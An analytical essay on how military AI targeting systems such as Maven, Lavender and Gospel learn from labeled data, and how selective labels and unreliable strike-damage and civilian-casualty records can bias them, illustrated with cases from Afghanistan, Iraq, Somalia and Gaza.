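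A commander cannot lawfully bomb a house he believes to be harmless just to see what is inside. If striking is the only way to learn, a force that obeys the law can't carry out the exploratory strikes these methods require, and its wrong decisions to leave targets alone should persist. This is a serious argument that the error favors restraint, but it relies on theorems that assume a strike always reveals the truth and leaving a target alone reveals nothing. False damage reports violate the first assumption. The second fails when a launcher that was left alone fires, because the force then learns of its mistake without a strike.

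### When to stop trying

The apple tasting theorems concern the number of mistakes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* examines how much reward a decision-maker should give up to learn. Accepting a case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, rejecting it earns nothing, and later rewards count for less. The best policy is to accept cases while the estimated success rate stays above a threshold, which starts low and rises towards c as results accumulate. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the decision-maker stops accepting cases for good, since no further results will arrive to change the estimate.

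A simplified example shows why the threshold starts low. Suppose a kind of strike either always works or never does, c is 0.5, and each case counts 10 percent less than the one before. If it works, the force gains 0.5 every time, worth 5 in total. If it doesn't, the force loses 0.5 once and stops. A first try is worthwhile whenever the chance that it works exceeds 1 in 11, although a force that already knew the success rate would require a rate of at least one-half. When success rates can lie anywhere between zero and one, a run of bad luck can make this optimal learner permanently give up a good kind of strike. So it strikes more at the start than the immediate odds justify, and the later errors it doesn't correct are failures to take strikes that were worth taking.

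The result changes if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the aim is the best average over an unlimited future. The decision-maker should then never stop completely, because any finite loss from learning averages out to zero. That policy would be hard to defend for air strikes. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the analysis to cases with different recorded features. If the number of feature combinations is finite, the best approach is to run a separate policy for each, so each policy could also stop early through bad luck.

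This argument depends on giving rejection a value of zero. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* calls the value of rejection "unknowable", because nobody observes what would have happened, and notes that setting it to zero is harmless only if it is the same in every case. In targeting it varies, since leaving a loaded rocket launcher alone can lead to deaths, while leaving a farm truck alone does no harm.

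### Harm that nobody traces to restraint

Data gathered only from strikes taken make waiting look safer than it is, because they include the harm done by striking but little of the harm done by waiting. When a bomb kills a family, investigators have a crater, a date and a unit that dropped it, but they may never connect a commander's decision to leave a bomb-maker alone with an explosion at a market four months later.

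A system that assumes waiting is worth zero may overvalue it rather than undervalue it. Suppose 70 percent of a group of suspected rocket stores are real threats, and the scoring is +1 for each threat stopped, −3 for each strike on a harmless site and −1 for each attack that waiting fails to prevent. A strike averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the system advises against it. But if waiting stops only one threat in five, waiting averages 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.42, and striking would have been better. If waiting stops half of the threats, its value is zero and the advice is right.

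Visible failures can also affect the people who use the system. In the first study of *Once bitten, twice shy*, participants played two rounds of blackjack. When a good decision turned out badly and they saw what they had missed, almost half switched to a worse one in the second round. Officers who have watched a well-founded strike go wrong may react the same way, though a card game is weak evidence about them.

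Each kind of harm is more visible in some wars than in others. A rocket that hits the force's own base is hard to overlook, and investigators will look for warnings that someone ignored. But the force may record a strike on the wrong car as a success if it happens in a town that neither soldiers nor reporters can reach. The argument is most convincing where outsiders can inspect the strike sites and where the threats that the force leaves alone do their damage later and elsewhere.

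### Recognizing a truck and deciding to bomb it

A model that only recognizes rocket launchers can learn from labeled photographs, so it may avoid the problem of missing outcomes. It doesn't estimate what a strike would achieve. If a force that uses it strikes too often, the cause is how people use its output.

Experiments suggest that people readily treat an identification as advice. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Without AI advice, nobody chose the person labeled C. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C, and all of them said they had trusted the AI.

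*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilians before deciding whether to use lethal force. Random advice from an AI lowered their accuracy by about 20 percent. But participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so in that setting bad advice to spare someone was more persuasive than bad advice to kill. A recognizer's errors therefore need not lead to more strikes.

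Working with a flawed system may also weaken the checks meant to catch its mistakes. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI made just as many errors once they worked without it. An analyst who has spent months with a targeting system may likewise judge its output less independently than one who has never used it.

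People can therefore treat a recognizer's output as a recommendation to strike, even though the model assigns no value to a strike. The resulting errors come from misplaced trust, and adding the missing outcomes for cases where no strike was taken would not fix them.

### What sets the direction of the error

The direction of the error also depends on which sites the force bombs. In the earlier example of the rocket stores, the force bombed the sites with the best corroboration, and the model became overconfident about the rest. But a force may prefer to raid its best-corroborated sites, because it wants prisoners and documents, and bomb only those that soldiers can't reach. Suppose 90 percent of the raided sites and 50 percent of the bombed ones are real threats, and their database entries look the same. A model trained on the strikes would give every site a 50 percent chance of being a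 real threat and recommend against bombing a well-corroborated site when no raid was possible.

| Condition | Error it produces |
|---|---|
| The force bombs the cases that unrecorded information makes strongest, and the model applies their success rate to the rest | Favors striking |
| The strongest cases go to capture, and bombs fall on more doubtful ones | Favors restraint |
| Analysts record failed strikes as successes, or lose the failures | Favors striking |
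| Analysts record failures honestly, and the force drops a type of strike after few trials | Favors restraint |
| The system values waiting at zero, but waiting often stops the threat | Favors striking |
| The system values waiting at zero, but attacks usually follow | Favors restraint |
| Labels come from evidence that exists without a strike, and people check identifications independently | Negligible |
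| The database holds everything relevant that the analysts knew, and similar cases were sometimes struck and sometimes not | Negligible for success rates |
| One option is better at every plausible value of waiting | Negligible for the choice between striking and waiting |

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and their effects don't necessarily cancel out. In the example with false records, the system permanently drops 250 of every 1,000 good types and permanently keeps 571 of every 1,000 poor ones. Which mistake is more common depends on how many good and poor types the force tries. If it tries more than about 44 poor types for every 100 good ones, the poor types kept outnumber the good types dropped.

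## What targeting systems in use learn from

No targeting system with much of a public record appears to have learned mainly from the results of strikes. Most learn from pictures or lists of names that people labeled, usually before anyone had decided whether to attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military system often doesn't apply to another, and this is true of the selective labels criticism too. Public sources describe fairly well how systems learn to identify targets, but they contain little about whether any system learns to predict a strike's immediate effects or its aftermath.

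### Maven's image models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, which it was collecting faster than analysts could watch. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) puts the footage from the Middle East at more than 4 million hours by 2019 and reports that thousands of people helped to label and sort the data. Some were airmen waiting for their security clearances, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). The Intercept (2019) reported that Figure Eight, which hires online crowd workers to annotate data, also supplied labelers.

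Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm there. Drones film a road whether or not anyone later bombs it, so surveillance footage can include many people and vehicles that nobody attacked. But it leaves out places where commanders never sent a drone. A Maven official said in 2018 that a model moved to a new region might make "a few silly mistakes at first".

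A later set of images had even less to do with strikes. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, said the military had collected a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels so that Maven's algorithms could recognize them.

By 2018 analysts could also correct the models in the field. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, for example, an analyst could press a "train AI" button, which saved the video frames from before and after the mistake. Staff relabeled the frames, developers retrained the model, and the new version could be in use about a day later. In Africa Command, staff went through this process six times in five days.

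These corrections are also a selected sample, because a false detection on the screen is easy to notice, but a person whom both the software and the analyst missed leads to no correction. Operators could also choose how confident the software had to be before it showed a detection, and a threshold of 80 percent would show them fewer false detections than a threshold of 20 percent. If corrections were the only new data, the model would probably come to mark too few people and miss targets. Relabeling should reduce this problem, because staff can label everything in the saved frames, including people the analyst overlooked.

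Strike results have entered the training data in at least one documented case. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image work in 2023, had not usually trained models to recognize destroyed equipment, but Albon (2023), in *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*, reported that it began doing so because of the war in Ukraine. Most pictures of burned-out tanks exist because somebody hit the tank, so these labels depend on strikes. But the task is to tell wrecks from working tanks, and the agency can get pictures of both. A model trained this way may help analysts assess damage or keep a crew from firing a missile at a wreck, but it does not learn what the tank would have done if nobody had hit it.

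NGA's own account, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, describes plans to turn more of its analysts' structured observations into labels, send more of their feedback to the models and explore synthetic labels. It also claims that Maven's models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Early models were much worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after they had found some uses for it.

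A correct detection can still contribute to a disastrous strike. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm laborers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, training Maven on more pictures of vehicles would not have prevented the mistake, because it had correctly detected a vehicle.

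### The Maven Smart System

Commanders view and act on Maven's detections in the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps shown in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The software puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, orders the strike and watches the effects through surveillance feeds. An algorithm can propose and rank the means of attack.

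The platform that recommends strikes therefore also handles the data needed to learn from them. CSIS does not report that anyone uses the results for training. The comparison in the demonstrations uses distance, fuel and time to strike, which engineers can calculate without labels from past strikes. It is not public whether the software also predicts how well each weapon would work against a given target.

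The options ranked in these demonstrations are all ways of striking. A user who would rather wait picks none of them, so waiting gets no score. But demonstrations leave out most of what a real staff does, which may well include discussing whether to wait or attempt a capture.

The platform also includes large language models, which answer analysts' questions and can suggest courses of action. Developers train these models on web pages, books and computer code. In 2025 NGA's director said the agency was starting to train industry models on its own reports, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). A language model's training text will have included accounts of sieges, arrests and ceasefires as well as air strikes, so it has not learned only from strikes. But the arrests described in that text are not necessarily a representative set, and nobody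 outside the military can check what these models advise when waiting would be better.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. The exercises measured efficiency, so they can show that a small staff handles targets quickly, but not what real strikes would achieve.

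Rejected targets probably leave some trace in the system, because people check the labels that the software proposes. People also told Manson that every piece of data carries a tag so that investigators can follow it through the system. There is some reason to doubt that this works well in practice. Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Maven with helping to identify targets for the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, which hit more than 85 sites. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the command later said it "did not know" about AI's role. If the command can't tell which strikes the software contributed to, it can't easily use their results to evaluate the software.

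American forces have recorded the results of alternatives to bombing before. Kraus mentions that an earlier Palantir platform, introduced in Afghanistan in 2011, showed that troops had raided a single location at least 20 times. Data like that could help an analyst judge what another raid would achieve. NGA also has a program called ASPEN, which studies normal activity at known sites to warn of events such as missile launches. This requires following sites that are still standing, and the resulting data are close to what a commander would need to estimate the outcome of waiting. No public source shows that either kind of data trains the software that recommends strikes.

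Outsiders are unlikely to find out soon. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Shabibi adds that the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria is also secret.

### An analyst's note about Minab

Evidence against a strike can exist without reaching the people who decide. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site in Minab where a girls' school was later bombed, and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting.

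The analyst's observation was missing from both the data and the decision, whereas the bail judge's impression of a defendant is missing only from the data. A model trained on the target database would have learned to treat the school as a military site.

Linking the two tools might not have been enough. CNN reported, in a story carried by the California television station KEYT, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did this for "expediency" at the start of the war.

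### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what is known about Israel's Lavender system comes from unnamed officers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched the population for people with similar characteristics. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and said it had a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

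The head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had already described a similar method in a public lecture in February 2023. He said his team had started with a few known members of a group and used data about them to find others. He also said that people made the final decisions, and that feedback from intelligence officers went back into the algorithm to improve it.

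Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabeled data. The known members have a label, but everyone else has none, because an unlabeled person may be a member whom nobody has found. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to handle such data under one strong assumption. Suppose the intelligence service has found the same share of members, c, among people with every combination of recorded features X. Then

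P(known member | X) = c × P(member | X)

A model that accurately estimates each person's chance of being a known member will then also rank people correctly by their chance of being a member, known or unknown, and dividing its scores by c gives that chance.

An intelligence service finds some members more easily than others. In an invented example, 1,000 people change phones often, and 200 of them are members, of whom the service knows 100. Another 1,000 people rarely use a phone, and 400 of them are members, of whom the service knows only 20. The model scores the first group at 10 percent and the second at 2 percent, although the second has twice as many members. The labels are missing because the service could watch some people more easily than others, so the error would arise even if the service had never carried out a strike.

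The labels may also have been wrong. One of Abraham's sources said Lavender's developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. That would raise the scores of civilians with similar jobs and habits.

Skynet, an American program, raised some of the same problems a decade earlier. It scored people in Pakistan from their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups, although Nadibaidze and colleagues think it was probably only one part of choosing targets. In 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup reported in Ars Technica that leaked slides showed its developers had data on just seven known couriers.

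Lavender probably didn't learn much from strikes on low-ranking suspects. Abraham's sources said that the military had stopped doing the usual damage assessments after these strikes to save time, and didn't always know whether the target was dead. Feedback from officers could more easily create a loop. According to the sources, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. If their approvals went back into the training data as confirmed members, the model would have been learning largely from its own predictions. There is no public evidence that this happened, since the officer's lecture predated the war.

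Gospel, a separate Israeli system, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military said that its goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a human researcher's identification. The labels are therefore probably researchers' judgments, which can exist for rejected sites as well as approved ones. A model trained on such judgments avoids the gap in the strike record, as the model of human decisions did in the child-maltreatment simulations, but it would still copy the researchers' mistakes.

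Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's target-producing machine had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that. He said the military attacked half of the machine's targets. Israel would therefore have had many recommended targets that it had not struck, and could in principle have followed what happened at some of them, but whether it did is not public.

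### Ukraine's combat video

Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian nonprofit system that gathers drone feeds, had stored 2 million hours of battlefield video from more than 15,000 crews since 2022. The video includes strikes and much else. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said AI could learn from it how to spot targets, choose tactics and judge how well weapons work.

Judging weapons means predicting the immediate effects of a strike. Full drone feeds are much better for this than a collection of successful hits because they can also show misses and flights on which a crew found a target but held its fire. A feed may also show what a spared soldier does next, until the battery runs low or the drone flies elsewhere.

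A separate government program gives drone units points, which they can spend on equipment, for hits confirmed by video. It creates a more selective set of clips, because units have little reason to submit their failures. Suppose crews hit 30 targets in 100 attacks with one type of drone and 60 in 100 with another. The submitted clips would show only the hits. Without a count of the attempts, an engineer can't tell whether the second drone works better or crews just use it more.

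The program does reward one alternative to killing. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that a unit earned 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 120 for using a drone to help capture one, since Ukraine can exchange prisoners. An attack with a 60 percent chance of killing is then worth 7.2 points on average, the same as an attempted capture with a 6 percent chance of success. Software built to maximize points would often choose capture, but it would assign no value to leaving a soldier alone, and the points data would not show how often attempted captures fail. The public accounts describe a system for rewarding and supplying units, and they don't establish that anyone uses the points to train targeting software.

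### Which systems learn only from strikes

| System | What it learns from | What it predicts | Do strike results return as training data? | Does anyone store rejected targets? | Does anyone log non-strike outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven image models | Images labeled by people | Identity | Yes, as images of destroyed equipment | Yes, as corrected detections | Not as far as is public |
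| Maven Smart System | Maven's detections and, for language models, large amounts of text | Identity; anything further is unclear | Not public | Probably, as rejected detections | Not public |
| Lavender | Known members of armed groups, according to unnamed officers | Identity | Unlikely for low-ranking suspects | Possibly, through officers' feedback | Not reported |
| Gospel | Probably researchers' judgments | Identity | Not public | Not public | Not reported |
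| Ukrainian video archive | Drone feeds, available for training | Identity and immediate effects | They are available for it | Yes, if a crew films a target and holds fire | Briefly, while the drone keeps filming |
| Ukrainian points program | Clips of confirmed results; no known model | Nothing, as far as is public | Not established | Not as far as is public | Yes, successful captures |

Maven's image models do not learn only from strikes taken, and neither does Lavender if the officers described it correctly. The same is probably true of Gospel. The Ukrainian archive contains much more than strikes, but a developer could train a model only on its clips of attacks. The points program's records come closest to covering only successful strikes, though they also include captures, and they are not known to be used to train any system.

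The Maven Smart System is harder to judge because it combines many models. Its image recognition and language models learn from sources other than past strikes, but it could also include a model that learns from past strikes to predict weapon effects. Such a model would be useful, and the armed forces have the data to build one. If it exists, the selective labels problem would apply directly to that model, even though the software that finds targets learned from ordinary surveillance video.

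## How reliable the recorded outcomes of strikes are

A model that predicts the effects of weapons would learn mostly from battle damage assessments, including any errors that analysts make consistently. The assessments are fairly reliable about whether a building fell down but much less reliable about who was in it. Most of the documented errors make strikes look more successful than they were.

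### What a damage assessment measures

American analysts assess strikes in three phases. They first judge physical damage from weapon video, drone footage or satellite pictures, often within hours. Next they judge functional damage, meaning whether the target can still function and how long repairs would take. A radar with an intact dish may be useless because the bomb cut its power, and a runway with a crater at one end may still be usable. Finally, they combine the results for many targets to estimate the effect on a whole system, such as an air defense network. The Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches a standard method for this work, following an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

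Physical damage is the easiest outcome of a strike to assess, but analysts can still get it wrong. After NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, American officials estimated that aircraft had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. Newsweek reported in 2000 that an Air Force team that searched the province had found 14 wrecks. NATO stood by a revised figure of 93 and said Serbian forces had removed wrecks. Even if NATO's revised figure was right, the first estimate was almost 30 percent too high.

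All three phases are about the target. Staff may separately estimate harm to civilians, but they often can't tell from the air who died. The last phase covers what followed, but only for the enemy's system as a whole, so it doesn't produce a label for any single strike. If fighting in a district subsides after forty strikes, an analyst can't tell which of them helped.

Analysts' expectations also affect what they report. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* recounts that the military had mistaken the water jugs the aid worker loaded into his car for explosives. Officials at first pointed to a second blast as a sign that the car had carried a bomb, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike righteous. A training label recorded in the first week would therefore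 have marked the strike as a success. The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the strike, once reporters had investigated. The inspector general who reviewed the strike cited confirmation bias.

### Counting the unidentified dead as enemies

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in northeastern Afghanistan that hunted particular people with airstrikes and ground raids. The slides classed the dead as "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. The intelligence source who supplied the slides said in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* that staff gave the dead this label unless evidence showed that a person was not a man of military age or was not an unlawful combatant. The New York Times had reported in 2012 that the Obama administration similarly counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless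 intelligence later cleared him.

One slide compared airstrikes and raids over five months of 2012. A "jackpot" meant that the force had killed or captured the person it was after.

| | Airstrikes | Raids |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 19 | 13 |
| Jackpots per mission | 70% | 48% |
| People killed | 155 | 2 |
| People captured | None reported | 61 |

All 155 people killed in the airstrikes were recorded as enemies killed in action (EKIA). At most 19 of them were the intended targets, so at least 136 were other people. Many of those 136 may have been fighters, but under this rule the EKIA label is almost no evidence that they were. A model trained on these entries would learn to predict that strikes like these kill only enemies.

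The 70 and 48 percent figures on the slide appear to be success rates. By that measure airstrikes did better, but they killed about eight people for each jackpot, whereas the raids killed two people in all and took 61 prisoners who could be questioned. Raids might not have worked at the places the force bombed, since commanders may have sent troops only where the ground allowed it. But a model trained to maximize jackpots per mission would recommend bombing, while one trained to avoid unintended deaths would probably recommend raids.

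Staff could also enter the label before they knew whom they had killed. In late October 2012, officers asked for permission to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander, and predicted that his death would reduce attacks on coalition and Afghan forces. They rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Within a week, a drone fired at a man they had matched to Munib's phone signals. The summary slide recorded one enemy killed in action, with confirmation that he was Munib still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. The Intercept could not establish whether NATO had disguised the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else, whom staff had already recorded as an enemy.

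In the slides, the military was much franker about the campaign as a whole. It called the loss of important al-Qaeda members "marginal" and said the effect on local groups that helped al-Qaeda would be temporary without a long campaign. The military recorded this disappointing assessment of what followed even though nearly every strike had a favorable label. A model trained on the individual strikes would not have reflected that assessment.

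Similar doubts arose about Somalia after March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told Amnesty International that the new rules let forces treat military-age men seen with known al-Shabaab members in certain areas as legitimate targets. U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) said his summary was inaccurate but, The Intercept (2019) reported, would not correct it, citing operational security. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under looser standards the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. If Bolduc was right, and staff used the same test to classify the dead, they could hardly ever discover a mistake, because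 a civilian who met the test before the strike would still meet it afterwards.

### Official counts and visits to the site

The best comparison of official counts with evidence gathered on the ground comes from Iraq. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 airstrikes in three areas in and south of Mosul after the Islamic State had lost control there. They interviewed survivors and checked what they learned against satellite images and the American-led coalition's own data. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's figures.

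The ground survey covered only three areas, and strikes on towns are more dangerous to civilians than strikes on open desert, so its rate may not hold for the whole war. But chance alone can't explain the gap. If the 103 strikes had been a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 12 and 28 percent, far above the coalition's figure of 0.6 percent. A model trained on the official labels would predict about six harmful strikes in every thousand, while the ground survey suggests about 200.

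Khan later obtained 1,311 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In *The Human Toll of America's Air Wars* (2021), she reported that investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Where the assessors acknowledged civilian harm, they attributed 4 percent of cases to misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters. At the casualty sites that The New York Times visited, the share was 17 percent. The difference matters because misidentification is the error that a targeting system most needs to learn from.

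Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017. By March 2019, AFRICOM's tally was 110 strikes and 800 dead "terrorists". Amnesty International investigated five strikes for *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians. A single confirmed civilian death is enough to contradict a count of zero, but the five cases can't give a rate for all 110 strikes, because investigators tend to look into strikes that have already drawn complaints.

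AFRICOM acknowledged its first two civilian deaths the next month, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018. It said that staff had learned of the deaths soon after the strike but had not properly reported them to headquarters. Staff had recorded the deaths correctly, but the official count still didn't include them. By early 2020, Airwars put civilian deaths as much as 6,800 percent above the command's figure, according to Somaliland Current. That is about 140 deaths, and the percentage is so large partly because the official count was two.

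People are much more likely to check a strike if they can reach the site. Popular Science's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle* describes how, between 2006 and 2010, American troops at outposts in the side valleys of the Pech River could hike to the scene of a strike, sometimes within hours, photograph it and talk to the families. Commanders probably rely most on airstrikes in places patrols can't reach. If so, the strikes with the most trustworthy labels differ from the rest, and keeping only the well-checked cases would make a dataset more accurate but less representative.

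The military sometimes acknowledges a large failure. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress in a report that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Engineers who retrained a model between the strikes and the report would not have had that finding. The public now has less information about strikes in Somalia than before. AFRICOM had declared at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by December 1, but *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that it stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. AFRICOM may still make them internally.

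### Intelligence that outsiders lack

American commands reply that they have intelligence that outside investigators lack. They can watch a site for days before a strike, listen to phone calls afterwards and ask informants who the dead were. Relatives may hide a dead man's membership of al-Shabaab, and local reporters may be afraid to mention it. An investigator who arrives months later can count graves but may not be able to tell whether the dead were fighters. A Pentagon official quoted in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* responded to Amnesty that the military uses all reasonably available information before deciding to use lethal force.

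This is a good reason not to treat every outside count as the truth, but it is a weaker defense of the official labels, because much of the secret intelligence about the dead is the same intelligence that led to the strike. If an informant was wrong about a man, rereading his report after the strike won't reveal the error. The quality of the intelligence is also in dispute. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there wasn't enough of it to justify the strikes.

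People with access to secret records don't always accept the official count either. Larry Lewis, whose research on strikes in Afghanistan was largely classified, found that drone strikes there were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft. He partly blamed the narrow view through a drone's camera. Another official figure listed 14 incidents of civilian casualties in a year of more than 1,800 night operations across Afghanistan. The source of the Haymaker slides, who had read after-action reports, called that figure "highly suspect".

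The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, and the military has accepted some outside evidence. AFRICOM told The Intercept in 2020 that it was assessing cases Airwars had submitted, and that the submission had led it to reopen several it had already assessed.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out whether Project Maven had reduced civilian harm. Katrina Manson reported that Maven's image recognition software reached Baledogle, a Somali air base used by American special forces, in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

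| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. A single strike on a crowded place could account for the 19. The change from 1 in 7 (roughly 9 strikes out of 64) to 1 in 5 (roughly 31 out of 153) could also be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

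Shabibi names other changes too, namely the looser rules of 2017, a shorter chain of approval and heavier use of private contractors. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes made under both sets of rules. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. The War Horse counts 33 declared strikes in Somalia from 2012 to the end of Obama's presidency, 19 of them in 2016. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in reporting archived as Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, found that strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia.

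The mix of strikes may also have changed, and that alone can reverse a comparison. In the invented figures below, both kinds of strike become safer after the force adopts the software, but it makes many more of the dangerous kind.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strikes, share of all strikes | 80% | 30% |
| Planned strikes that harm civilians | 10% | 8% |
| Strikes called in by troops under fire, share of all strikes | 20% | 70% |
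| Strikes called in by troops under fire that harm civilians | 30% | 25% |
| All strikes that harm civilians | 14% | 20% |

The totals in this example match the Somali ones, although the software in it did no harm and may have helped. Other invented figures would fit the same totals with software that made every strike more dangerous. Knowing Somalia's real mix of strikes in each period would help to narrow the possibilities, but the effects of the rule change and the software change would still be hard to separate.

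The counts are uncertain, partly because other forces also bomb Somalia. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which had American support. AFRICOM also doesn't claim every strike that Airwars attributes to it. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) found that AFRICOM had claimed 245 of 329 likely American strikes sampled from Airwars' data.

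In the study, documented harm did not fall after Maven arrived, either in total or per strike, which counts against any claim that the software made the war visibly safer. The study doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. It also doesn't rule out that harm would have risen further without the software. Palantir answered that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures from Somalia.

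### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

To compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, someone has to know which were which. The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi construction student, suggests that the American military may not know. He was standing a few meters from a parked car when an American strike hit it during the raids of February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven supported those raids. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in them, and Airwars identified that civilian as al-Rawi. The military sent his family a letter of condolence dated January 2025.

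Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two answers from a Central Command spokesperson to Airwars and The Independent, who had asked whether AI played a part in the strike. The spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" of it, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described. Both answers can be true, because if nobody logs the use of AI, an investigator who searches the file will find no indication of it, whether or not the software was involved.

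The military's routine civilian-harm assessments are mainly meant to determine whether civilians were harmed. Airwars has read hundreds of them, including many from the collection released to The New York Times, and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

Without a log of which strikes used AI, overall figures are of very little use for estimating how often AI-assisted strikes harm civilians. Suppose 20 percent of all strikes harm civilians and half of all strikes use AI. The rate for AI-assisted strikes could then be anywhere from zero (if the rate for other strikes is 40 percent) to 40 percent (if the rate for other strikes is zero). Outsiders usually don't know what share of strikes used AI, so they can't narrow the range even that far.

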